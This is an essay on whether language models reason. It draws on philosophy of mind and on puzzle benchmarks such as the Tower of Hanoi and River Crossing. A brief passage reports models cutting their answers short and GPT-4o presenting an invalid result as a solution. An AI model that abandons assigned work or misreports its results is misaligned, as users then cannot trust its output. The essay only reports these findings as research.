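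In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson considers how a child goes from having no thoughts to having them. Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, quotes him as saying that we lack "a satisfactory vocabulary for describing the intermediate steps". We can describe a mindless thing in physical terms and a person in terms of beliefs and reasons, but neither vocabulary suits a creature in between.

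Our lack of a vocabulary for creatures in between does not show that there are none. We may just not have studied the subject well enough to need one. Davidson could reply that we lack more than a label. If we say that an infant half believes there is a cat in the tree, we are still using the words "cat" and "tree" with all their usual connections, and the infant has few of those connections. This makes it hard to say exactly what the infant thinks, but it is less clear that it prevents us from saying that the infant thinks at all.

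Rakoczy describes experiments in which thinking seems to develop in stages. From about eight months, infants search behind a screen for an object that has disappeared there. From about ten to twelve months, infants who see one object go into a box, and then a different object come out and go back in, keep searching if they find only one. At about eighteen months, when an experimenter hides an object in a small container and moves the container in and out of larger ones, infants search every place the object could be. Psychologists usually interpret this as reasoning by elimination, in which the infant infers that if the object isn't in one place, it must be in one of the others. Cats, dogs and monkeys reach the first of these stages, and great apes pass the eighteen-month test too.

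Rakoczy concludes that there are half-formed minds and a continuum of abilities, and follows other psychologists in calling the early ones "proto-conceptual". A follower of Davidson can object that this word labels the problem without solving it. The experiments show that behaviour develops in stages, but Davidson disputes that the early stages involve thought. His position then has the awkward consequence that an infant's search through a set of containers belongs in the same class as the rusting of iron in damp air. In *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, Pérez takes a more moderate view. She thinks Davidson's notion of thought suits questions about knowledge, but is the wrong one for explaining how thought begins.

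Davidson also had another argument for a sharp line. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. Whoever has attitudes such as hope and desire has beliefs.
2. Whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whoever has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that only creatures with language have such attitudes. Roskies accepts that hopes and desires require beliefs, but she objects that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes the rest of the argument work. One possible meaning is the understanding that another person can believe something false. By the usual tests, children understand this only at about four, yet two-year-olds say that they think the ball is under the bed, and it is hard to deny that they believe it. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs much earlier, but if so, they have the concept before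 they have language.

Having the concept of belief could instead mean only understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson offered surprise as a sign of this understanding. Infants who can't yet talk look longer at events that violate their expectations, so by that sign they have the concept without language. Looking longer may not be the kind of surprise Davidson had in mind, because the infant may not notice that one of its own beliefs has turned out false. But then we need a way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart in a creature that can't answer questions. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, asks why believing something should require a concept of belief at all.

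If Davidson is nevertheless right, his argument sets a minimum for reasoning, because reasoning requires thoughts. In his summary of *Rational Animals* on PhilArchive, he counts neither a snail nor a week-old infant as rational, though the infant will probably become so. A creature above the minimum doesn't have to think well, since Davidson is willing to call it rational however confused, contradictory or mistaken its attitudes are. The minimum may not be sharp either. If no particular beliefs about trees are essential, it is hard to see how the dog could need an exact number of beliefs.

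Davidson's argument does not settle whether language models reason. They produce language fluently, which no nonhuman animal does. But Davidson thought a creature gets the idea of an objective world by communicating with someone else about things they can both perceive, and a program trained only on text has not done that.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Suppose you wake up, remember that it rained in the night and conclude that the streets are wet. Paul Boghossian (2014), in *What is Inference?*, asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought causing another. He contrasts it with a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks there is a lot of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man doesn't infer the second from it. Boghossian answers that in an inference the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion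 and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition.

One can accept the example of the depressed man and still think that inference is only a matter of causes. His gloomy thought would have followed a cheerful thought about anything, so perhaps he fails to infer because the connection between his thoughts doesn't depend on what follows from what. On this view, a process that reliably led from premises to what they support would be an inference. A defender of the taking condition will say that such a process isn't enough, because a person might have one and find that conclusions just came to her, with no idea why she should believe them.

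People may not always take something to support their conclusion when they reason. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Susanna Siegel describes someone in a post office queue who listens to the clerk talking to another customer and comes to think the clerk is kind. He couldn't say what about the clerk led him to think so. He seems to have inferred it from what he heard, though he may not have taken anything in particular to support it. Boghossian could answer that this is not the kind of reasoning he means, or that people can take something as support without being able to put it into words. The second answer would make it harder to be sure that young children, animals or computer programs don't do it too.

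If taking is a further belief that these premises support this conclusion, then the thinker seems to need another inference to get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion. That inference would require yet another belief, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw a similar lesson for psychology, that a mind cannot consult an explicit rule for everything it does, so it must work in accordance with some rules without consulting them. Boghossian avoids the regress by denying that taking is a belief. He connects it with following a rule, and suggests that we may have to accept rule-following as something we can't explain in simpler terms. This leaves us with no independent way to find out whether a language model follows rules in this sense.

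The taking condition makes reasoning all or nothing only if taking doesn't come in degrees, which is doubtful. A student reading a proof may see clearly why one line follows, have a vague sense of why the next does, and accept the third because the textbook says so. Even if taking were all or nothing at each step, she could take seven of ten steps to be supported and accept the other three on trust. Her reasoning would then come in degrees in the way Pavese describes.

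Taking also has a rough behavioural counterpart. Someone who draws a conclusion because of certain premises should give it up when she learns that one of them is false, other things being equal, and should keep it when she learns that an irrelevant remark was false. Researchers can measure how often a language model does this. Passing such a test would not prove that the model satisfies Boghossian's condition, since a process that merely responded to logical relations would pass too. Frequent failure would be evidence that the model's stated premises are not its reasons, as is the finding that many steps in a chain of thought have little effect on the answer.

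### Heuristics that reach more or less far

According to The Decoder, Chan replied that the Apple study rests on a false dichotomy between real thinking and rote memorisation, since people and machines both do most of their reasoning somewhere in between. Any agent with limited computing power in a complicated world has to rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work in many cases and fail in some. People, for example, catch balls without solving equations of motion. A learner may start by memorising single examples, go on to shallow heuristics and end with broader rules, so generalisation is an advanced form of memorisation. Chan would judge a language model by how widely its heuristics apply, not by whether it uses them.

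A pupil learning to tell which whole numbers are divisible by 4 might start by remembering a few, such as 12, 24 and 36. She then notices that they are all even and starts to call every even number divisible by 4. She is now right about 75 in every 100 numbers (all 50 odd ones and 25 of the 50 even ones). Later she learns to check whether the last two digits form a number divisible by 4, which always works because 100 is divisible by 4, so the earlier digits make no difference. Her methods cover more and more cases, and the fully general rule is the last in a series that began with memorised examples.

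A critic could say that the last stage is different in kind, because the pupil who knows why the last two digits are enough has a reason for her answer, while the pupil who goes by evenness is only following a pattern. The example of catching a ball has a similar weakness. It shows that people can succeed with a heuristic, but a fielder running for a catch is not obviously reasoning. Chan's argument therefore supports the claim that success generalises by degrees better than it supports the claim that everything on the scale is reasoning.

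But even the strictest reasoning involves heuristics. Every step of a proof must be valid, and a mathematician can check this using the rules of logic. Those rules don't determine which of the many valid steps she should try next. For that she relies on experience of what has worked on similar problems, which may serve her well in algebra and badly in geometry. So two mathematicians who never accept an invalid step can still differ greatly in how much they can prove.

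The charge of a false dichotomy applies to the argument from general rules, which leaves out anything between a perfect rule and no rule, but not to every sceptic about language models. The sceptic who debated eggsyntax, for instance, accepted a middle category of systems that are "sort of" intelligent.

### Partial understanding

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made "sort of" a technical term. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he considers a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that doctors help sick people without knowing that they have to qualify, or that someone could pretend to be one. Dennett says she "sorta" believes that her father is a doctor. Her understanding will grow as she learns more, and there need not be a particular day when she starts to believe it fully. He thinks creatures acquire understanding in general bit by bit, by adding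 one limited competence to another.

If Dennett is right, Davidson was wrong to think that we have no words for the stages in between. We can say that the child partly believes that her father is a doctor, and specify which questions she can and can't answer. One may object that she instead fully believes something simpler, such as that he makes people better. But there are many simpler things she might believe, and what she can say and do may not single out one of them. The simpler belief would also have to turn into the complete one at some point, so the change would be a series of small jumps that nobody can locate instead of a gradual one.

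Partial understanding of a premise also limits what someone can infer from it. The child can conclude that her father could help a sick friend, but not that he must have passed examinations. As she understands the word better, she can draw more of the conclusions that follow from the premise. This is a graded version of systematicity, in which people become able to make related inferences gradually rather than all at once.

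### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a similar case in sections 156 to 171 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He uses "reading" in the limited sense of saying aloud what is on the page, whether or not one understands it. A beginner looks at a word and happens to make the right sound. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says that it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and eventually the teacher says that he can now read. This raises the question of whether the teacher was wrong about the earlier word, but Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense here to ask which word the pupil read first. We could decide to count the first of the first fifty words he gets right in a row, but we would not have discovered anything about him by doing so.

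As with tallness, there can be clear cases at each end without a sharp line between them. So the example allows for a minimum for reading, as long as the minimum has no exact location. But it is a reason not to assume that a learner who has begun to reason must at some point have drawn a first inference.

Wittgenstein also describes a series of cases between reciting a text from memory and spelling out every word with no help from memory or context. Most reading falls somewhere in between, and someone who reads the numbers off a clock face would struggle to say how much of it is reading. A language model that solves a familiar puzzle may likewise be relying partly on what it has stored and partly on what it works out.

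One natural objection is that we can't name the first word a pupil reads only because we know too little about the brain. Perhaps a connection forms there at a particular moment, and the first word he reads is the first he says by means of it. Wittgenstein replies that we have no evidence that there must be such a connection, and assume it only because the explanation seems so natural. He allows that asking for the first word read would make sense for a machine that turned marks into sounds, since one could say that it first read when someone connected certain wires. Language models are machines, and researchers can save copies of one during training and examine how each copy computes its answers. They may find that the mechanism behind some kind of inference appears all at once. If it forms gradually, they will have the same difficulty naming the first inference as the teacher has naming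 the first word.

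## Whether sudden failures and sudden gains reveal a threshold

A language model's success rate can drop from nearly perfect to zero when a puzzle gets slightly larger. It can also jump when developers train a slightly larger model. A smoothly changing ability can produce sudden changes like these in a score, depending on how the tester marks the answers and how quickly the problems get longer. A sudden change therefore doesn't by itself show that there is a threshold with reasoning on one side and none on the other.

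### Four puzzles of increasing size

The best-known sudden failure comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study behind the argument from general rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose puzzles over mathematics exams partly because they suspected that exam questions had appeared in the models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. Testers can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

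Their four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The boat held two people for the smallest versions and three for the rest. Blocks World was a version of the block-stacking puzzle that other researchers had used to test o1.

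The researchers mainly compared models that use a long chain of thought with models that don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model related to R1. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked the moves in each answer. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle, though the solution didn't have to be the shortest. There was no partial credit, so one illegal move in a list of 1,023 made the whole attempt a failure.

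On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs for the reasoning models. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most of the available tokens were unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well the models can use extra computation.

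The mistakes also came early. The eight-disc tower takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around the 50th. The number of moves alone did not predict failure. Claude almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. There it usually went wrong at about the fourth move.

### Faults in the test

Some of the recorded failures were on puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing cannot be solved for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their study, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

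Lawsen also argued that the larger Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 discs need 82,000, which exceeds the models' token limit. The revised study dropped everything above 12 discs. But the answer for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

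He suggested that the models were stopping early, and cited an answer that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan found something similar when he reran the Hanoi test. From nine discs on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct general procedure and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tried ten discs on DeepSeek-R1. Its chain of thought soon described generating all the moves by hand as "impossible", and the model began looking for a shortcut. If this is typical, the test measures something different beyond about eight discs. Stopping early would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

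Asking a model for fewer moves at a time tests this explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had a model move one disc at a time and showed it the new position after each move. That did not delay the collapse either. Early stopping therefore probably explains much of the failure at ten discs and above, but not all of the failure at eight.

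In River Crossing, by contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but struggled with four or five pairs when it held three. With four seats, the solver can repeat an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. With three seats, it has to search for one of a few safe sequences. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. If a tester switched to the larger boat at six pairs, a graph of success against the number of pairs could show a collapse at five and a full recovery at six.

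### Tools, people and reliability

Models did much better when they could write programs. A few trials by Lawsen supported Chan's point that they can write one for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. They may have learned that program from textbooks, so a result in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) is more informative. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes wrongly answered that the puzzle was logically impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method failed in a simulation, and it then switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tools, ran a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as a solution, so the tools alone don't explain o4-mini's success.

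Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, not to get the puzzles solved. They compared the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. That is a fair reason to forbid tools when testing unaided work. But a student who wrote and debugged the software would also have shown some understanding, which a mark of zero for unaided work would not reflect.

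Goedecke asked how many people could write out a thousand Hanoi moves correctly. Some could, but many would lose patience or make a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. In his words, "Reasoning for ten steps is still reasoning". He later acknowledged that he had focused too much on the Tower of Hanoi, since the models failed at other puzzles after far fewer moves. Boredom or fatigue would not explain a person's failure at a puzzle of 11 moves, though that person might still be able to reason about other things.

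The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, accepts that many people make mistakes with eight discs, and calls this a weakness in the study's argument. He answers that people invented computers and calculators to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so a general artificial intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. When people fail, it is often because they lack memory, and he thinks that can't excuse the failures of a program with gigabytes of it.

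This is a reasonable standard for a machine that will run something important, but it measures reliability rather than reasoning. A pocket calculator meets it for arithmetic without being a general reasoner, and a brilliant mathematician who makes slips in long sums does not. Marcus also quotes a different argument from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors. Mirzadeh argues that the models' process can't be logical because they did no better when the researchers gave them the procedure and they only had to follow it. This argument doesn't assume that people have no limits.

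Goedecke found this result unsurprising, because the models already knew the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the same thing happened with Checker Jumping, whose solution is probably less familiar. But the procedure they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when one leads nowhere, so following it can take far more steps than the solution. The Hanoi result is easier to interpret, and it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure rather than finding it.

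### How small errors produce a cliff

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. Its chance of making *m* correct moves in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *m* times, or *p*ᵐ. For *n* discs, *m* is 2ⁿ − 1. The chances of complete success at three levels of accuracy are:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
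|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model usually succeeds with seven discs and practically never with 13, even though its accuracy per move is the same. This happens because each added disc slightly more than doubles the number of moves. The solver has to move the smaller stack twice and the new disc once, so if *P* is the chance of success with *n* discs, the chance with *n* + 1 discs is *p* × *P*², where *p* is the accuracy per move. Squaring *P* barely changes it when it is close to 1, but makes it tiny when it is already small. If we plotted success against the number of moves instead, no point on the curve would stand out, because every additional 100 moves would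 multiply the chance of success by the same 0.90.

Khan and colleagues use this calculation to argue that the collapse may be what probability theory predicts for a good but imperfect system. The formula can be checked because it predicts how the success rate should change from one puzzle size to the next. If a system succeeds 80% of the time with seven discs, it should succeed about 64% of the time with eight. Marcus reads the study's graph as showing that Claude succeeded a little under 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. That drop is much steeper than the formula predicts, so accumulating independent slips cannot fully explain Claude's results. Such slips can still produce a steep drop, however, so a steep drop alone does not establish a threshold.

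### What the calculation leaves out

Real mistakes are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. The task supplies both the plan and the facts. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but without a chain of thought, even the best of them got all of the first 15 steps right less than half the time.

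The models' accuracy on single steps also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the number of errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors there were, the more often the models got the next step wrong. This makes sense for a program trained to continue text in the way it has been going. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before each answer did not. In models with this problem, an early error makes later ones more likely, so accuracy per step is lower in a long task than in a short one.

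Some steps are also harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for a puzzle and asked for one move at a time from each position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had similar trouble on a few moves with 15 checkers of each colour.

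A few hard moves can make an average misleading. Suppose a solver has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 99 moves right and a 30% chance on one more. Its average accuracy is about 99.2%, which by the formula would give it a 45% chance of completing all 100 moves, but its real chance is 27%. Repeating each move doesn't help much. If each move is a choice between two options and the solver takes the majority of three tries, a 90% chance rises to 97%, but a 30% chance falls to 22%.

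Random variation was not the main cause of the Apple results. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable one. This should have helped if unlucky picks had caused the failures, but R1 failed completely with eight discs, where it had succeeded 18% of the time with random picks. Su and colleagues found that their model also tended to settle into one pattern of moves at each size, and solved the puzzle only if that pattern was right. This looks more like a mistaken method than a series of random errors.

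The formula errs in the other direction by treating every mistake as final, when a model can correct a wrong move in its chain of thought before giving its answer. The formula also doesn't account for a model that stops attempting the problem, which would make success drop faster than any accumulation of errors.

### Newer models on similar puzzles

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The method uses a separate call to a language model for each move, samples several answers and accepts one once it leads the others by enough votes. It also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable. Voting works well on this puzzle because errors are rare and spread out. The collapse at eight discs was therefore not a fixed limit on what one can do with language models, although the surrounding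 program contributed to the result by keeping track of the solution's progress.

The same approach did less well on Checker Jumping, as one would expect from its hard moves. When o4-mini made each move in isolation, it could not get past 11 checkers of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé then had it work out several moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, and it reached 13 of each colour, which takes 195 moves. Different models had trouble with largely different moves. This suggests that the puzzle itself does not contain a barrier to this kind of program, since such a barrier would probably make the models fail in the same places.

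Reasoning models can also now carry out much longer tasks without help. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the running total of many numbers in a single answer, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% on each. But addition is an easy case, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position after the previous move.

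The broadest of these tests still found sudden failures. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with five or more levels of difficulty. Average success fell most between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level but failed at the Tower of Hanoi on the fourth, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded sometimes. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level. The level at which models failed varied, and their ranking depended on the puzzle.

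Utsho and colleagues propose that a genuine reasoner's performance should decline gradually as problems get harder, while a system relying on pattern matching should fail abruptly. But their paper also gives the formula *p*ᵐ and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. A solver that followed the right procedure with rare, random slips would fail abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi, so abrupt failure can't be a sign that the procedure is missing. They also define the point of collapse as the point where success falls fastest, which every declining curve has, even a gentle one.

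Their levels have no natural spacing either. If the fourth level were much harder than the third, success would drop suddenly there even for a solver whose success falls steadily as difficulty rises. Comparing puzzles by what they require makes more sense. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes three properties that limit how well such programs can learn a puzzle, namely how local a move's effects are, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows with the puzzle's size.

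All the models in these tests are older than the ones behind the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. The sizes at which the tested models failed are therefore out of date, but the same problems of interpretation apply to any later model that fails at a larger size.

### Sudden gains and strict marking

By the same formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move has almost no chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle, while one with 99.9% accuracy solves it about a third of the time. Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success *s* as ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so improvements that look trivial on short tests can make long tasks possible.

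In 2022 several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly above a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and gets credit only if all of them are right. As a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. With credit for each correct digit, the improvement would be steady.

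"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains come from the way answers are marked, using arithmetic problems and models of the GPT-3 family. Under exact marking, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but when answers were scored by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of test problems showed that small models that had scored zero on a shorter test were in fact doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict ways of marking. The paper also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by using a strict enough measure.

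The jump still matters. Someone who needs the exact product of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so for that person the model does become useful quite suddenly. Partial credit can also mislead. A pupil who always gets the first and last digits of a product right may be estimating the size and multiplying the last digits, without knowing how to do long multiplication. Her partial score might rise smoothly as she improves at these tricks, then jump when she learns the method. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a strict score is weak evidence of a threshold, but some abilities may still have one.

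### Grokking

Some small networks suddenly begin to solve new problems long after they have learned the old ones perfectly. Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They showed each network some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing. In one experiment, the network got all its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but it kept failing the test examples for much longer and reached nearly perfect accuracy on them only after close to a million steps. The researchers called this "grokking", after a science-fiction word for understanding completely.

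From outside, the program seems to memorise for a long time and then suddenly understand. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They found that it represented numbers as positions around circles and added them by combining rotations. This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs absent from the training data.

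Because they knew the method, they could track how it developed. They first kept only the rotations' contribution to the network's output, and found that this part began to improve while the ordinary test score was still poor. They then removed only the rotations, and found that the network increasingly depended on them for its training examples. The general method was developing alongside the memorised answers, which continued to interfere with it. The training procedure's penalty on large weights gradually removed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped during this removal, when most of the general method was already in place.

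It would be hard to name the training step at which this network first added two numbers, just as it was hard for the teacher in Wittgenstein's example to name the first word his pupil read. Yet the network began with only stored answers and ended with a general method. A difference in kind between two methods can therefore develop gradually, with the network using a mixture of both in between. However, this was a tiny network trained on one operation, and other mechanisms in larger models might form more abruptly.

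### Results that would show a threshold

Measuring accuracy on single moves, from many positions and at many puzzle sizes, is a better test for a threshold than plotting complete solutions. If that accuracy stays level and predicts how often the model completes the whole puzzle, a steady error rate is enough to explain the failures. A sharp drop, say from 99.9% to 50% between seven and eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, would be evidence for a threshold if it remained when the model had plenty of tokens, saw the current position and did not stop early. Pushkin and Abbé found no such drop for o4-mini up to 12 discs when the model also had the strategy.

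Even a sharp drop would only show how far the model's reasoning extends. A person who can plan six moves ahead in chess but not seven has a limit but still reasons about the first six. To show that a model was not reasoning at all below the limit, a tester would have to find that its successes came from stored answers. The tester could check this by starting the seven-disc puzzle with the discs scattered over the three pegs. A model that had memorised the standard list of moves would fail, while one with a general method would do about as well as before, allowing for the extra work of finding the first move.

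To test whether a sudden gain reveals a threshold, researchers would need to save copies of a model at short intervals during training and compare several measures. If partial credit, performance on new problems and the strength of the internal mechanism all jumped from one copy to the next, the change would be hard to explain by how answers were marked. A wide gap between models would also be evidence of a threshold. If a large and varied group of models split into those that almost never solve a given type of new problem and those that nearly always do, with hardly any in between even under lenient marking, the gap would be a natural place to draw the line for that type of problem.

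## Uneven reasoning across subjects and wordings

A threshold that fits one type of problem may not fit another, because a solver can be far above it in one subject and far below it in the next. Psychologists have tested people for decades on transfer, the ability to use what they learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. People often fail these tests, even though we might expect someone who understands how an inference works to be able to make it in any subject.

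### Transfer in people

In the best-known version of the Wason selection task, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, and typically about one in ten gets it right.

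In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a problem of the same form. The students imagined being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each standing for one drinker, showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

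The two versions may call for somewhat different reasoning, since the police officer looks for people who break a rule, while the person with the letter cards checks whether a rule is true. Familiarity is not the whole explanation either, since Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, found that American students did much better with an unfamiliar rule about postage on sealed envelopes once the experimenters gave them a reason for it. People seem to have a fairly general method for reasoning about what is permitted that they don't apply to arbitrary rules about letters.

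People sometimes know an idea that would solve a problem but don't think to use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and a 1983 follow-up, using a problem about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would have no effect. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students find it unaided. Some students first read a story about a general who can't march his whole army to a fortress along one road, because a large force would set off mines. He sends small groups along different roads so that they arrive together. About 30% of the students who read this story then solved the tumour problem, and about 75% did once the experimenters hinted that the story might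 help.

So most of the students could apply the idea, but fewer than half of those did so without the hint. As with Jaster's two pianists, each success rate is correct for its own condition. Students used the idea without a hint more often if they had compared two different stories with the same solution, which suggests that varied examples help people notice what problems have in common.

In arithmetic, transfer can fail in both directions. For *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann bought goods from five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, and asked them for totals and change. The children got 98% of these sums right. On a later formal test, they solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the problems written as bare numbers. One child correctly charged 140 cruzeiros for four coconuts at 35 each. On paper, the same child got 200 for 4 ×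 35 by adding the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of afterwards.

Five children are a small sample, but Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi (*Children's Arithmetic Skills Do Not Transfer between Applied and Academic Mathematics*, *Nature*, 2025). Researchers went to the stalls as customers. They might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child would have to work out the total, 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and the change, 163 rupees. Nearly all the children could do such sums at work, but they failed at sums that were no harder when these were set in the abstract form that schools use. Memorised answers, help from others, stress and lack of incentive did not explain the difference. The researchers also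 tested 471 schoolchildren who had never sold anything. These children did better than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

Which group is better at arithmetic depends on the weight one gives to each kind of sum, just as the ranking of the two solvers depended on how much algebra and geometry counted.

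### Harder cases, combined skills and new strategies

Researchers can choose what a language model practises and then measure how far the benefit extends. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMEGA*, using 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at graded levels of difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, with 1,000 problems in each round of training.

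The benefit partly extended to harder cases of the same problem. According to a summary by Dziri (2025), also titled *OMEGA*, training on levels 1 and 2 improved the model's success by an average of 38 percentage points on new problems at those levels and 19 points on harder ones. The gains varied widely between subjects. On logic puzzles, where the model had started at 30%, it gained 61 points at the familiar levels and 53 at the harder one. In geometry, where it had started below 15%, it gained 31 points at the familiar levels and 8 at the harder one. For finding the greatest common divisor, even training on levels 1 to 4 left success at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

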